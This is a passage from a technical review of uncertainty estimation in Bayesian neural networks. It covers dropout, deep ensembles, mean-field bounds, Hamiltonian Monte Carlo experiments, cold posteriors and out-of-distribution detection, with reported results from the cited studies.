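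The spread depends heavily on the chosen dropout rate p. Suppose 50 hidden units contribute equally to an average prediction of 1, with p = 0.05. The output has variance p / (50(1 − p)) ≈ 0.001 and standard deviation 0.03, whether the network was trained on a hundred observations or a million. Data affect the spread mainly by changing how much each unit contributes to the prediction. Osband and colleagues showed in 2018 that in linear models, with a fixed dropout rate and a fixed penalty, the uncertainty does not shrink as data accumulate.

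### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced deep ensembles in 2017. The user trains several networks, often five, on the same data from different random starting weights and averages their predictive distributions. The variance of the networks' mean predictions serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Deep ensembles use no explicit prior or posterior over weights. People who call them Bayesian point out that a network's posterior has many separate peaks, and that ordinary training with a penalty on squared weights finds one of them. An ensemble then approximates the Bayesian model average with a few points at different peaks, while a single mean-field Gaussian usually covers the area around one peak. Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles the best of the methods they survey and attribute this to their coverage of several peaks.

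An ensemble weights its networks equally, regardless of how much posterior probability lies around each one's peak, and ignores the width of those peaks. The networks can also all learn the same function. Adding networks makes the ensemble's average more stable, but that average, unlike HMC's, does not generally converge to the posterior average.

Some ensembles come closer to Bayesian inference. Pearce and colleagues (2020) train anchored ensembles, which penalize each network's weights for their distance from that network's own random draw from the prior, instead of from zero. If the model is linear in its weights and each member's training outputs also have simulated noise added, every member is an exact posterior draw, for the same reason that pathwise conditioning works. *Repulsive deep ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) adds a term that pushes the networks apart.

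### Convex variance under dropout

Foong, Burt and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units,

f(x) = b + Σᵢ vᵢ h(aᵢ + uᵢ·x)

and dropout on the hidden units only. They prove that the variance of f(x) is then a convex function of x, which means that along any straight line it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends.

The proof takes three steps. Dropout on the hidden units makes the output weights vᵢ random but leaves aᵢ and uᵢ fixed. The output weights are independent, so the variances of the terms add:

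Var f(x) = Var(b) + Σᵢ Var(vᵢ) · h(aᵢ + uᵢ·x)²

The quantity aᵢ + uᵢ·x is linear in x. The square of its ReLU is convex, since it is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other. The coefficients in the sum are variances, which are never negative, so the sum is convex too.

The argument uses only the independence of the output weights, so it holds for any values of the trained weights and any dropout rate. A better optimiser, a different prior or longer training cannot change the result.

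To see why correlation matters, suppose we have data at x = −1 and x = 1, and we want to be certain of the function's value at both points but uncertain of it at 0.

h(x + 1) − 2h(x) + h(x − 1)

is 0 at −1, 1 at 0 and 0 at 1. Multiplying it by a random height with variance s² gives exactly the uncertainty we want. In the network, this means that the three output weights always keep the ratio 1 : −2 : 1, so they are perfectly correlated. If the weights keep the same individual variances, s², 4s² and s², but become independent, the variance is 0 at −1, s² at 0 and 8s² at 1. The changes in one weight no longer cancel the changes in another, and the function swings most where it should pass through the data.

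The theorem does not cover deep ensembles. An ensemble can contain one network with a tent of height 1 and another with a tent of height −1, which give the same output at both data points but different outputs between them.

### The bound for mean-field Gaussians

Mean-field inference also makes the input weights random, so the variance no longer has to be convex. Foong, Burt and colleagues prove a weaker bound. Take two points p and q on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it. At any point r between them that is closer to the origin than both,

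Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

The same bound holds on lines that run parallel to one of the input axes and cross the point where that input is zero.

The proof splits the variance into two parts. The first, due to the output weights, is an average of convex functions and so is convex. The second, due to the input weights, is a sum over hidden units, in which unit i contributes its output variance times the square of the mean of vᵢ. The input to a unit, z = a + ux, has variance s_a² + s_u²x², because a and u are independent, and this is smallest at x = 0. If the mean of u is positive, the variance of the unit's output grows as x increases from zero, and for x > 0 its value at −x is never larger than at x. If the mean is negative, the reverse holds. Each unit's contribution at r is therefore no larger than its contribution at one of the two ends, so the sum over units at r is no larger than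 the sums at the two ends added together.

In the two-point GP example from the background section, the standard deviation was 0.1 at the observations, x = −1 and x = 1, and the 90% interval at x = 0 was the mean ± 0.98. Under these limits, if a one-layer network had the same standard deviation at the observations, its 90% interval at x = 0 could be at most ± 0.16 with dropout and ± 0.23 with a mean-field Gaussian, assuming a roughly Gaussian output.

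These limits matter only if exact inference in the same networks gives wider intervals between clusters. Exact inference does not do so in every model. In Bayesian linear regression, for instance, the variance is always convex. To test this for networks, Foong, Burt and colleagues trained a one-layer network with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in a two-dimensional input space, near (−1, −1) and (1, 1). They drew 250,000 HMC samples as a reference and also computed the exact posterior of the infinite-width GP. The two were almost indistinguishable, and both had much wider error bars between the clusters than at the data. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident in the gap as at the data, so the narrow intervals came from the approximations and not from the network or its prior.

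Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) found the same problem on real data in an earlier workshop paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*. They sorted each of the standard regression datasets they used by one input at a time and held out the middle third for testing. On two of the datasets, energy and naval, mean-field inference did about as badly as an ordinary network with no distribution over its weights. The ordinary network's log-likelihood was lower than that of the linearised Laplace approximation by dozens or hundreds. A Gaussian forecast loses about 100 in log-likelihood when the outcome lands 14 standard deviations from its mean.

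With the usual random split, mean-field inference was among the best methods on these datasets. Random test points are mostly close to training points, so this split hardly tests uncertainty in gaps between them. The linearised Laplace approximation was the only method that did well on the random split and avoided very poor results on the gaps. It keeps the correlations between weights, which are necessary in the tent example.

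### Choosing which data to label

Active learning uses a model to select its own training data, usually by labelling the input where the model is least certain. Foong, Burt and colleagues tested this on the Naval dataset, which has 11,934 observations of 14 inputs each. Each model started with five random observations, and 50 more were added one at a time, either by taking the one with the highest predicted variance or by choosing at random. The table gives the root mean squared error on test data after the last addition, averaged over 20 runs. The first number in each cell is for selection by variance and the second is for random selection. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

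| Hidden layers | Infinite-width GP | Mean-field inference | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04, 0.12 | 0.94, 0.15 | 0.69, 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04, 0.13 | 0.46, 0.23 | 0.36, 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04, 0.15 | 0.35, 0.28 | 0.38, 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05, 0.16 | 0.31, 0.32 | 0.45, 0.47 |

Choosing points by variance cut the GP's error to about a third of the error from random choice. For one-layer mean-field inference, choosing by variance made the error six times larger, leaving the model barely better than always predicting the average. Apart from the GP, only three-layer dropout gained clearly from active learning, by about 10%.

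The inputs in this dataset form clusters, and most of their variation lies along one direction, so some clusters sit between others. The one-layer mean-field network was most confident about clusters near the origin that it had never sampled. It kept sampling the outer clusters and missed many of the inner ones entirely, as one would expect from the bound. Dropout instead failed because its variance stayed high around clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it returned to them.

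Foong, Burt and colleagues picked this dataset because they had seen active learning with approximate networks fail on it, so the results do not show how common such failures are. They used the infinite-width GP as the reference because running HMC after each new observation would have taken too long. The approximate networks also had larger errors than the GP on randomly chosen data, especially with more layers, so they have problems besides poor error bars.

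### Two or more hidden layers

The limits on what these distributions can represent disappear with a second hidden layer. Foong, Burt and colleagues prove that for any continuous mean function m(x) and any continuous non-negative variance function V(x) on a bounded region, some ReLU network with two hidden layers and a mean-field Gaussian distribution matches both as closely as desired. They prove the same for dropout on hidden units.

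The mean-field construction uses two units in the second hidden layer. The earlier weights have almost no variance, so these units compute nearly fixed functions of x. The first computes m(x) minus its minimum. Its output weight is fixed at about 1 and the output bias adds the minimum back, so this unit supplies the mean. The second computes √V(x), and its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, which gives the output a variance of V(x). In the tent example, one second-layer unit can compute the whole tent and a single random output weight can set its height, so the weights don't need to be correlated.

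The result fails if dropout also applies to the inputs. If the network has one input variable, dropout turns it off with probability p, and the network then makes the same prediction at every point. So if the standard deviation of its predictions is below ε at two points, the average predictions there differ by at most 2ε√(2/p), whatever the network's depth. With p = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.13.

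Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that depth makes the mean-field approximation much less restrictive, because products of independent weights can be correlated. For example, in the network f(x) = c(ax₁ + bx₂) with a, b and c independent, the slopes ca and cb can be correlated because they share the factor c. They prove that with three layers of weights and no activation functions, every pair of entries in the combined weight matrix can be correlated. They also extend the two-layer result from the mean and variance to the whole predictive distribution at each input.

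These theorems prove that good settings of the weight distributions exist, but maximising the ELBO may not find them. Foong, Burt and colleagues tested this on the two-cluster data, using networks with one to ten hidden layers. At 300 points along the line between the clusters, they divided the standard deviation of the infinite-width GP by that of each approximation. Both approximations were somewhat underconfident at the data and often overconfident by a factor of ten in the gap, and adding layers did not help.

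They then started with a two-layer network whose mean and variance already matched the reference, and the extra width in the gap disappeared as they trained it on the ELBO. This suggests that the objective is at least partly responsible. One explanation is that the ELBO's data term involves only the training inputs, so the width of the intervals in the gap affects the ELBO only through the penalty. The existence proof relies on weights with almost no variance, and each weight with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds about 4.1 to the penalty, even if its mean is zero.

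Farquhar and colleagues did obtain wider intervals in a gap between data. They trained networks on noisy observations of a sine wave in two separated ranges. A one-layer mean-field network had almost no extra uncertainty between the ranges, while a three-layer one had a good deal, though less than HMC. They described this as a demonstration that mean-field networks with this extra uncertainty exist. They trained one network of each depth for it, after trying different balances between the prior and the data. Foong, Burt and colleagues kept the standard balance, so the two experiments do not contradict each other.

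Farquhar and colleagues also question how far the one-layer bound applies to typical deep learning. In ten dimensions, for example, it only limits the variance inside a cube around the origin to the sum of the variances at the cube's 1,024 corners, a very loose limit. It also does not limit the uncertainty of a classifier's decisions, only that of numerical outputs. But in an experiment with five inputs and randomly placed clusters, Foong, Burt and colleagues found the same missing uncertainty on lines that the bound does not cover, with both one and three hidden layers.

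For large networks, Farquhar and colleagues compared published ImageNet results for methods that treat weights as independent with results for methods that model correlations. Accuracy was similar, but calibration was mixed. One method with independent weights had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.029, against 0.080 for a method with correlations. But ignoring correlations roughly doubled the ECE of SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through, from 0.020 to 0.046 on one network and from 0.028 to 0.057 on another. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that correlations matter less in large models, which the accuracy figures support better than the calibration figures do.

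### Very wide networks

Mean-field approximations can also fail in wide networks. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma et al., 2022) proves this for activation functions that satisfy h(−z) = −h(z), such as the hyperbolic tangent. For a fixed dataset with Gaussian noise, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior as the network widens, whatever its depth. The exact posterior instead approaches the posterior of the infinite-width GP.

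The proof for one hidden layer of H units compares the penalty with the change in the prediction that it allows. Under independence, the average output is

E f(x) = (1/√H) Σⱼ E[vⱼ] · E[h(zⱼ)]

Both expectations are zero under the prior, so both the output weights and the hidden weights must have non-zero means for the prediction to be non-zero. The KL penalty includes half the sum of the squared means, so that sum is at most 2·KL. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average output is at most a constant times KL/√H.

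The penalty at the optimum cannot exceed the improvement in fit over the prior, and Coker and colleagues show that this improvement has an upper limit that does not depend on the width H. The average prediction therefore shrinks to zero as H grows. For example, with a penalty of 10 and 10,000 hidden units, their bound limits the average prediction at x = 1 to 0.09.

In a test with two observations, −1 and +1, networks with more than about 1,000 units gave average predictions within 0.01 of zero. The theorem does not hold for ReLU networks, and Coker and colleagues construct a dataset on which the best approximation still learns from the data at any width. Even so, ReLU networks fitted the data worse as they widened on every dataset they tried.

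The theorem applies when the network is extremely wide relative to the number of observations, N. It is sufficient for the width to grow faster than N^(L+1), where L is the number of hidden layers. With 1,000 observations and one hidden layer, that means far more than a million units, so the theorem alone does not imply that ordinary networks trained on large datasets will fail.

### Variational training of large networks

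Shen, Daheim and colleagues trained networks of realistic size with a mean-field Gaussian in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024). Their method, IVON, works much like Adam, the standard optimiser, and uses almost the same amount of compute. Adam keeps a running estimate of the scale of each weight's gradient. IVON instead keeps an estimate of the curvature of the loss and uses it to set each weight's standard deviation, which is smaller when the curvature is higher.

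They trained a version of GPT-2 with 773 million weights from scratch and reached a perplexity of 12.6, against 13.0 with a version of Adam. Perplexity measures prediction error on unseen text, and lower is better. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 image classifier reached 77.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.022, against 75.2% and 0.066 with the version of Adam, and 76.6% and 0.038 with stochastic gradient descent.

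They also compared several methods on CIFAR-10 photographs, using a smaller network. The ensembles contain five networks each.

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Older mean-field method (Bayes by Backprop) | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
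| Ensemble of IVON networks | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

IVON and Bayes by Backprop both use an independent Gaussian for each weight, so the large difference in their results comes from how the networks are trained. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' view that optimisation causes much of the poor performance of mean-field networks. Both ensembles had better log-likelihoods than any single network, although IVON and dropout had lower ECE.

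The test images come from the same source as the training images, so these scores are like those on the random splits, where mean-field inference had already done well. Shen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which IVON's error bars do widen in the gap between clusters. One plot is not enough to establish how reliably this happens, and they did not repeat the gap splits or the active-learning test.

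More recent work often applies variational inference to only part of a large language model. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) apply it to low-rank adapters, small matrices trained on top of a finished model. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) instead makes the feed-forward units random and reports useful uncertainty from them. A distribution over adapters or units describes uncertainty about only those parts and treats the remaining weights as known.

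## Experiments that sample the exact posterior of a network

A Bayesian neural network can have poor error bars because of the approximation to its posterior, the prior, or a likelihood that misdescribes how the data arose. To separate these causes, researchers can draw weights from the exact posterior and average the resulting predictions. This tests the network together with its prior and likelihood, without an approximation such as a mean-field Gaussian or dropout. Exact sampling takes so much computation that the most careful experiments use small networks.

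### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

HMC treats a setting of the weights as the position of a puck sliding without friction over a landscape. The height of the landscape is

U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

so plausible weights lie in the valleys. The formula omits the marginal likelihood p(D), because it only shifts the whole landscape up or down.

To produce a sample, the program gives the puck a random momentum m, with one standard Gaussian number per weight. It then simulates the slide in many small steps, using the gradient of U to update the momentum and the momentum to update the weights. At the end, it compares the total energy H = U(w) + ½|m|² with its value at the start and accepts the new weights with probability

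min(1, exp(H_start − H_end))

If the program rejects the proposed weights, it counts the old weights again. A perfect simulation would conserve the Hamiltonian H, so the program would accept every move. The accept-or-reject step corrects the errors from using finite steps, so in the long run the samples follow the exact posterior.

HMC assumes nothing about the posterior's shape, so researchers use it to judge other methods. Gillis and Trappenberg describe full-batch HMC, which computes every gradient on the whole dataset, as the gold-standard reference, and note that approximations that need less compute often differ from it substantially.

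Convergence can take a very long time, though. The two-weight network f(x) = v·u·x from the background section has one posterior peak with positive weights and one with negative weights. To get from one to the other, the puck must cross a ridge about 49 units of energy high, and fewer than one in 10²⁰ random momentum draws gives it enough energy to do so. In practice, a chain of samples stays at one peak. This is harmless here because both peaks produce the same functions, but in a larger network a chain could miss peaks that produce different functions.

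### Sampling a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10

The largest experiment of this kind is in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021). It used a ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, and 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs. The prior was an independent Gaussian with variance 1/5 for each weight.

The amount of computation depends on how far the puck must slide. If the posterior were a round Gaussian with standard deviation α, the puck would swing with period 2πα, and a quarter of a swing would give a sample independent of the last one. With the prior's α of 0.447, a quarter swing takes 0.70 units of time. At a step size of 0.00001, that is about 70,000 steps, each of which needs a full pass through the data, called an epoch. Longer steps would need fewer epochs, but in a trial with steps five times as long, the acceptance rate fell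 from 72% to 46%.

Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. All 870 samples, including the discarded ones, took over 60 million epochs, compared with 500 for ordinary training of one network. They spread the work over 512 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for machine learning. Each sample took about an hour, so each chain took about 12 days.

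They compared HMC with ordinary training, a deep ensemble of 50 networks, mean-field variational inference and several minibatch samplers. A minibatch sampler estimates each gradient from a small part of the data and skips the accept-or-reject step, so it needs much less computation but is biased. The table includes two of them, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) and a version with momentum and a cyclical step size. Agreement is the share of test photographs for which a method's top class matches HMC's. HMC's own agreement compares one chain with the other two.

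| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Accuracy on corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| Cyclical minibatch sampler | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary training | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |

On ordinary test photographs, HMC was more accurate than the ensemble, mean-field inference and a single network, and had the best log-likelihood. It also had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 and on film reviews. The deep ensemble's predictions were about as close to HMC's as SGLD's were, and much closer than those of mean-field inference, although people often call ensembles non-Bayesian.

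HMC's lead was smaller on calibration. Ordinary training had the worst expected calibration error on all three datasets, and the other methods were comparable to each other. On CIFAR-10, HMC was somewhat underconfident: its accuracy was higher than its confidence. The deep ensemble and mean-field inference followed the ideal calibration curve most closely. For this network and prior, exact inference improved accuracy and likelihood over the usual approximations but did not give the best calibrated probabilities.

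HMC's averaged predictions were much better calibrated than those of its individual samples. For some photographs, one sample gave the true class a probability near 1 and another gave it a probability near 0. Averaging gave the true class a moderate probability in these cases.

Izmailov and colleagues also sampled networks with 50 hidden units on five small regression datasets, which required only one graphics processor. HMC usually matched or beat the other neural-network methods on both prediction error and log-likelihood, often by a clear margin. The comparison did not include an exact GP.

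Changing the prior had little effect. On the film reviews, a Gaussian prior, a mixture of two Gaussians and a heavier-tailed logistic distribution gave accuracies from 86.3% to 86.9% and calibration errors from 0.024 to 0.029. Accuracy and likelihood were also higher than with ordinary training at every prior variance tested. All three priors treat the weights of the same network as independent, so the test covers a narrow range of priors over functions.

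Izmailov and colleagues compared the three chains with each other to check whether they had converged. The chains agreed well in their predictions but not in all of their weights. This supports using the predictions as a reference, but comparing chains cannot rule out that all three missed a region of the posterior.

They also tested whether the network's confidence separates CIFAR-10 photographs from out-of-distribution inputs. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

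| Source of unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

ODIN and Mahalanobis are designed to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Mahalanobis measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. HMC beat the ensemble on both sets, but by only 0.004 on CIFAR-100. On house numbers, which look nothing like the training photographs, HMC did much worse than ODIN and Mahalanobis.

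### Failure on corrupted images

HMC had the lowest average accuracy on corrupted inputs, which surprised Izmailov and colleagues. The average, given in the last column of the accuracy table, covers 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, each at five intensities. At high intensities, a single ordinary network was more accurate than the 720 HMC samples combined. Researchers had often recommended Bayesian averaging for corrupted inputs like these.

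Chance variation in sampling is unlikely to explain HMC's poor performance on corrupted images, because separate HMC chains agreed with each other on 86% of them, more than any other method agreed with HMC. The minibatch sampler whose predictions were closest to HMC's was also less accurate on corrupted images than SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that an approximate Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

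Several of the same researchers explained the failure in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021). They start from the MNIST digits, whose corner pixels are black, with value zero, in every training image. The product of such a pixel and its first-layer weight is always zero, so the data contain no information about the weight. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for this weight is exactly its prior. Each posterior sample therefore has random weights on these pixels. Ordinary training with a penalty on squared weights pushes them to zero, where the prior density is highest.

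The random weights do no harm until a corrupted image has nonzero pixels in its corners. Suppose that 100 dead pixels each receive noise with standard deviation 0.5, and that the prior variance of their weights is 1. Across posterior samples, they then add a random number with standard deviation of about 5 to the input of each hidden unit. A ReLU unit that should receive −1 and output 0 will instead output about 1.5 on average, because it sets negative inputs to zero but passes positive ones on. A unit that should output 1 will output about 2.5 on average.

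In a linear model, the random contributions would average to zero, so the mean prediction would stay the same and only the error bars would widen. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues point out that GP regression is protected in the same way, because its mean prediction equals the prediction of the most probable function. Unconstrained weights can damage a network's average prediction because the network is nonlinear.

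Dead pixels are one example of a linear relation among the inputs. If all the training inputs satisfy such a relation, for example because two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data cannot constrain the corresponding combination of first-layer weights, and its posterior again equals the prior. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, the same holds for linear relations within the patches the filter covers. Noise breaks these relations, while shifting or rotating an image mostly preserves them. HMC did much better on shifted and rotated digits than on noisy ones.

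Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise to MNIST digits along selected directions. Noise along the 50 directions in which training images vary least hardly affected the ordinary network but badly degraded HMC's averaged predictions. Along the 50 directions in which the images vary most, the two were about equally robust. This also explains why a deep ensemble does well, since each member has near-zero weights along the unused directions and the average prediction therefore barely depends on them.

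HMC can be much less accurate than ordinarily trained networks on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 photographs with the strongest pixelation, the HMC average for the ResNet-20 was 44% accurate, while the ordinary network was 69% accurate. On MNIST digits with added fog or brightness, HMC with a Laplace prior was no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%.

The problem comes from the prior, under which a corner pixel is as likely to matter as a central one. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed instead giving the first-layer weights a Gaussian prior with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs and ε is a small constant. Weights along directions in which the inputs never vary then have a prior variance of only ε. This prior uses the training inputs but not their labels. It made HMC competitive with deep ensembles on many corruptions,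 although HMC still did worse than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 photographs with changed contrast.

### Cold posteriors

A year before these HMC experiments, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reached a much less favourable view of the exact posterior. They sampled from

p_T(w | D) ∝ [ p(D | w) · p(w) ]^(1/T)

where T is a temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. At T < 1 it is a cold posterior, which is narrower. Cooling to T = 0.1 has the same effect as counting every observation ten times and also sharpening the prior. For example, if a coin with a uniform prior on its chance of heads lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, the cold posterior at T = 0.1 is the one for 70 heads in 100 tosses. The standard deviation of the chance of heads falls from 0.13 to 0.05, although nobody has tossed the coin again.

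Wenzel and colleagues found that T = 1 did not give the best predictions, although on average it should if the prior and likelihood are right. With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, predictions at T = 1 were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration error all improved at temperatures below 0.1, and predictions at T = 0.0001 were still better than the ordinary network's. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

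Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1. They found that many earlier papers had cooled their posteriors without drawing attention to it, in one case because of a programming mistake. Researchers using variational inference did something similar when they multiplied the KL penalty in the ELBO by a factor such as 1/10.

Their sampler used minibatches, so its errors were an obvious possible explanation. It passed the checks they devised on the simulated momentum and gradients. On synthetic data generated from the prior, the sampler agreed closely with HMC, and both did best at T = 1, as theory predicts.

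#### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation, a standard technique that replaces each training photograph at every step with a randomly cropped or mirrored version. They reran Wenzel and colleagues' code on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation, using two ways of normalising the signals inside the network. The table gives test accuracy.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | T = 1 | T = 0.1 |
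|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four percentage points with augmentation but lowered it without, and log-likelihood followed the same pattern. Izmailov and colleagues' HMC runs on the film reviews, which had no augmentation, also had the best accuracy and log-likelihood at T = 1, although calibration was slightly better at lower temperatures.

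With data augmentation, the network learns from many versions of each photograph, but the likelihood counts each photograph only once. The extra versions add information that the likelihood leaves out, so the posterior is too wide, and cooling narrows it. The posterior at T = 1 is not the correct Bayesian answer here, because the likelihood is wrong. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) proves that tempering approximates the posterior of a model that includes the correlations between versions of the same image, and matches it in simplified settings.

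The table also limits what we can conclude about practice from the HMC results. Without augmentation, the best accuracy was 86.9% with this sampler and 89.6% with HMC. A sampler that takes little compute reached 91.1% with augmentation and a cold posterior, although this procedure is approximate and has no clean Bayesian interpretation.

#### Other explanations

Data augmentation cannot fully explain the cold posterior effect. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) built augmentation into the likelihood in a principled way and still found that cooling helped. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci (2021) found that augmentation is sufficient but not necessary to produce the effect, and doubted that any single fix exists.

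Aitchison proposed in 2021 that the cold posterior effect comes from how people build datasets. If they keep only photographs that several people label the same way, each label carries as much evidence as several independent labels. A standard likelihood counts each label once and so overestimates the noise in the labels. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) concludes that the proposed causes all seem to involve a model that underfits the training data or overestimates the noise in the labels. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) finds that cooling helps only when the ordinary posterior underfits.

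HMC's underconfidence on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this view. It may mean that, even without augmentation, the label noise assumed in the model was higher than the noise in the dataset.

Cooling can also compensate for a poor approximation. In the previous section's linear model with two correlated weights, the best mean-field approximation had almost twice the exact prediction variance at the input (1, −1) and a twentieth of it at (1, 1). The exact variance is small at (1, −1) because the training inputs lie mostly in that direction, as ordinary test inputs will. Cooling the approximation to T = 0.51 multiplies its variance by 0.51, which matches the exact variance at (1, −1) but makes the error at (1, 1) worse.

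*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) makes this point for Gaussian models, where a suitable temperature can recover the exact posterior's predictions without changing the mean. Tuning the temperature on ordinary test data would not reveal the damage at unusual inputs.

In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) measured how much the approximation matters. They applied seven inference methods and four families of prior to three image datasets without augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. Mean-field methods improved greatly with cooling, while methods that train several networks and push their weights apart improved little. Switching between Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors hardly changed the results. Cheng and colleagues fixed the scale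 of each prior and chose training settings by accuracy, so the priors might matter more with tuning. An earlier study by Fortuin and colleagues used sampling and found that heavy-tailed priors reduced the cold posterior effect.

These results make it hard to judge Bayesian inference by the cold-posterior effect. The effect's strength depends on the data pipeline, the likelihood, the prior and the approximation, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) still describes it as not completely explained. In practice, users tune the temperature on held-out data, much as they recalibrate GP intervals, and this tuning gives no assurance for inputs unlike the held-out ones.

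### Exact inference and unfamiliar inputs

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that whether a Bayesian neural network is uncertain about out-of-distribution inputs depends on the prior. Many researchers expect it to be uncertain there because the functions that fit the data should disagree elsewhere. In the paper's example, only two functions are possible, and they differ everywhere. A little data shows which one is right, and the epistemic uncertainty vanishes at every input, including inputs far from the data.

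A GP with a squared exponential kernel does behave as people expect, as in the two-point example from the background section. Its prior variance is the same everywhere and its covariance falls with distance, so observations reduce uncertainty only near the training inputs.

The ReLU kernel from the section on infinite width has neither property. Suppose the version without bias is given one observation with noise variance 0.01 at an input x of length 1. The exact posterior standard deviation of the function is 0.30 at 3x, which is two units from x, and 0.67 at an input of length 1 perpendicular to x, which is only 1.4 units away. The uncertainty is lower at the input further from the data because the prior forces the function to be a straight line along the ray through x.

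D'Angelo and Henning computed exact posteriors for infinite-width networks on a two-dimensional dataset with two clusters. With ReLU units, the uncertainty tracked the location of the data poorly. It did much better with cosine or radial basis units, whose kernels resemble the squared exponential. They found similar patterns when they sampled networks of moderate width with HMC.

They also fitted the infinite-width ReLU network to 1,000 MNIST images at a time, treating the choice between two digits as a regression problem. The most uncertain test digit had a much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. Because they selected these extreme cases, the comparison shows that the uncertainty can rank the two kinds of image wrongly, but not how often this happens.

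Good predictions can also conflict with caution far from the data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted two GPs to data from a periodic function. The one with a periodic kernel had about half the squared test error of the one with a squared exponential kernel, 0.014 against 0.029, and a higher marginal likelihood. But it was also confident far outside the range of the data, where it predicted that the pattern would continue. The GP is not miscalibrated if the pattern does continue, but its confidence there means it cannot be used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

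The evidence comes mostly from low-dimensional regression, and a large network with learned features may behave differently. But HMC's modest score of 0.881 for detecting house numbers suggests that the problem persists at the scale of a ResNet-20.

### Samplers for larger networks

Since 2021, researchers have mostly tried to reduce the compute that sampling needs rather than make it more exact. They commonly train several networks in the ordinary way and start a short chain from each. In *Position*, which argues that sampling is the future of Bayesian deep learning, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) report that the sampling phase now takes about as long as the initial training, where it once took 10 or 100 times longer. The table shows a selection of the results they collected from several studies. Log-likelihoods are averages per test example, and higher is better in every row.

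| Network | Weights sampled | Measure | Baseline | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11 million | Log-likelihood | −0.30 (deep ensemble) | −0.26 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | 22 million | Log-likelihood | −0.99 (deep ensemble) | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Log-likelihood | −0.56 (averaged weights) | −0.31 |
| Llama 3 language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar text | 0.80 (ordinary training) | 0.95 |

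On the wide convolutional network, sampling also reduced a measure of calibration error from 0.014 to 0.005, but it raised the language model's loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40. Advocates of sampling selected these results, and most of the comparisons use a single baseline.

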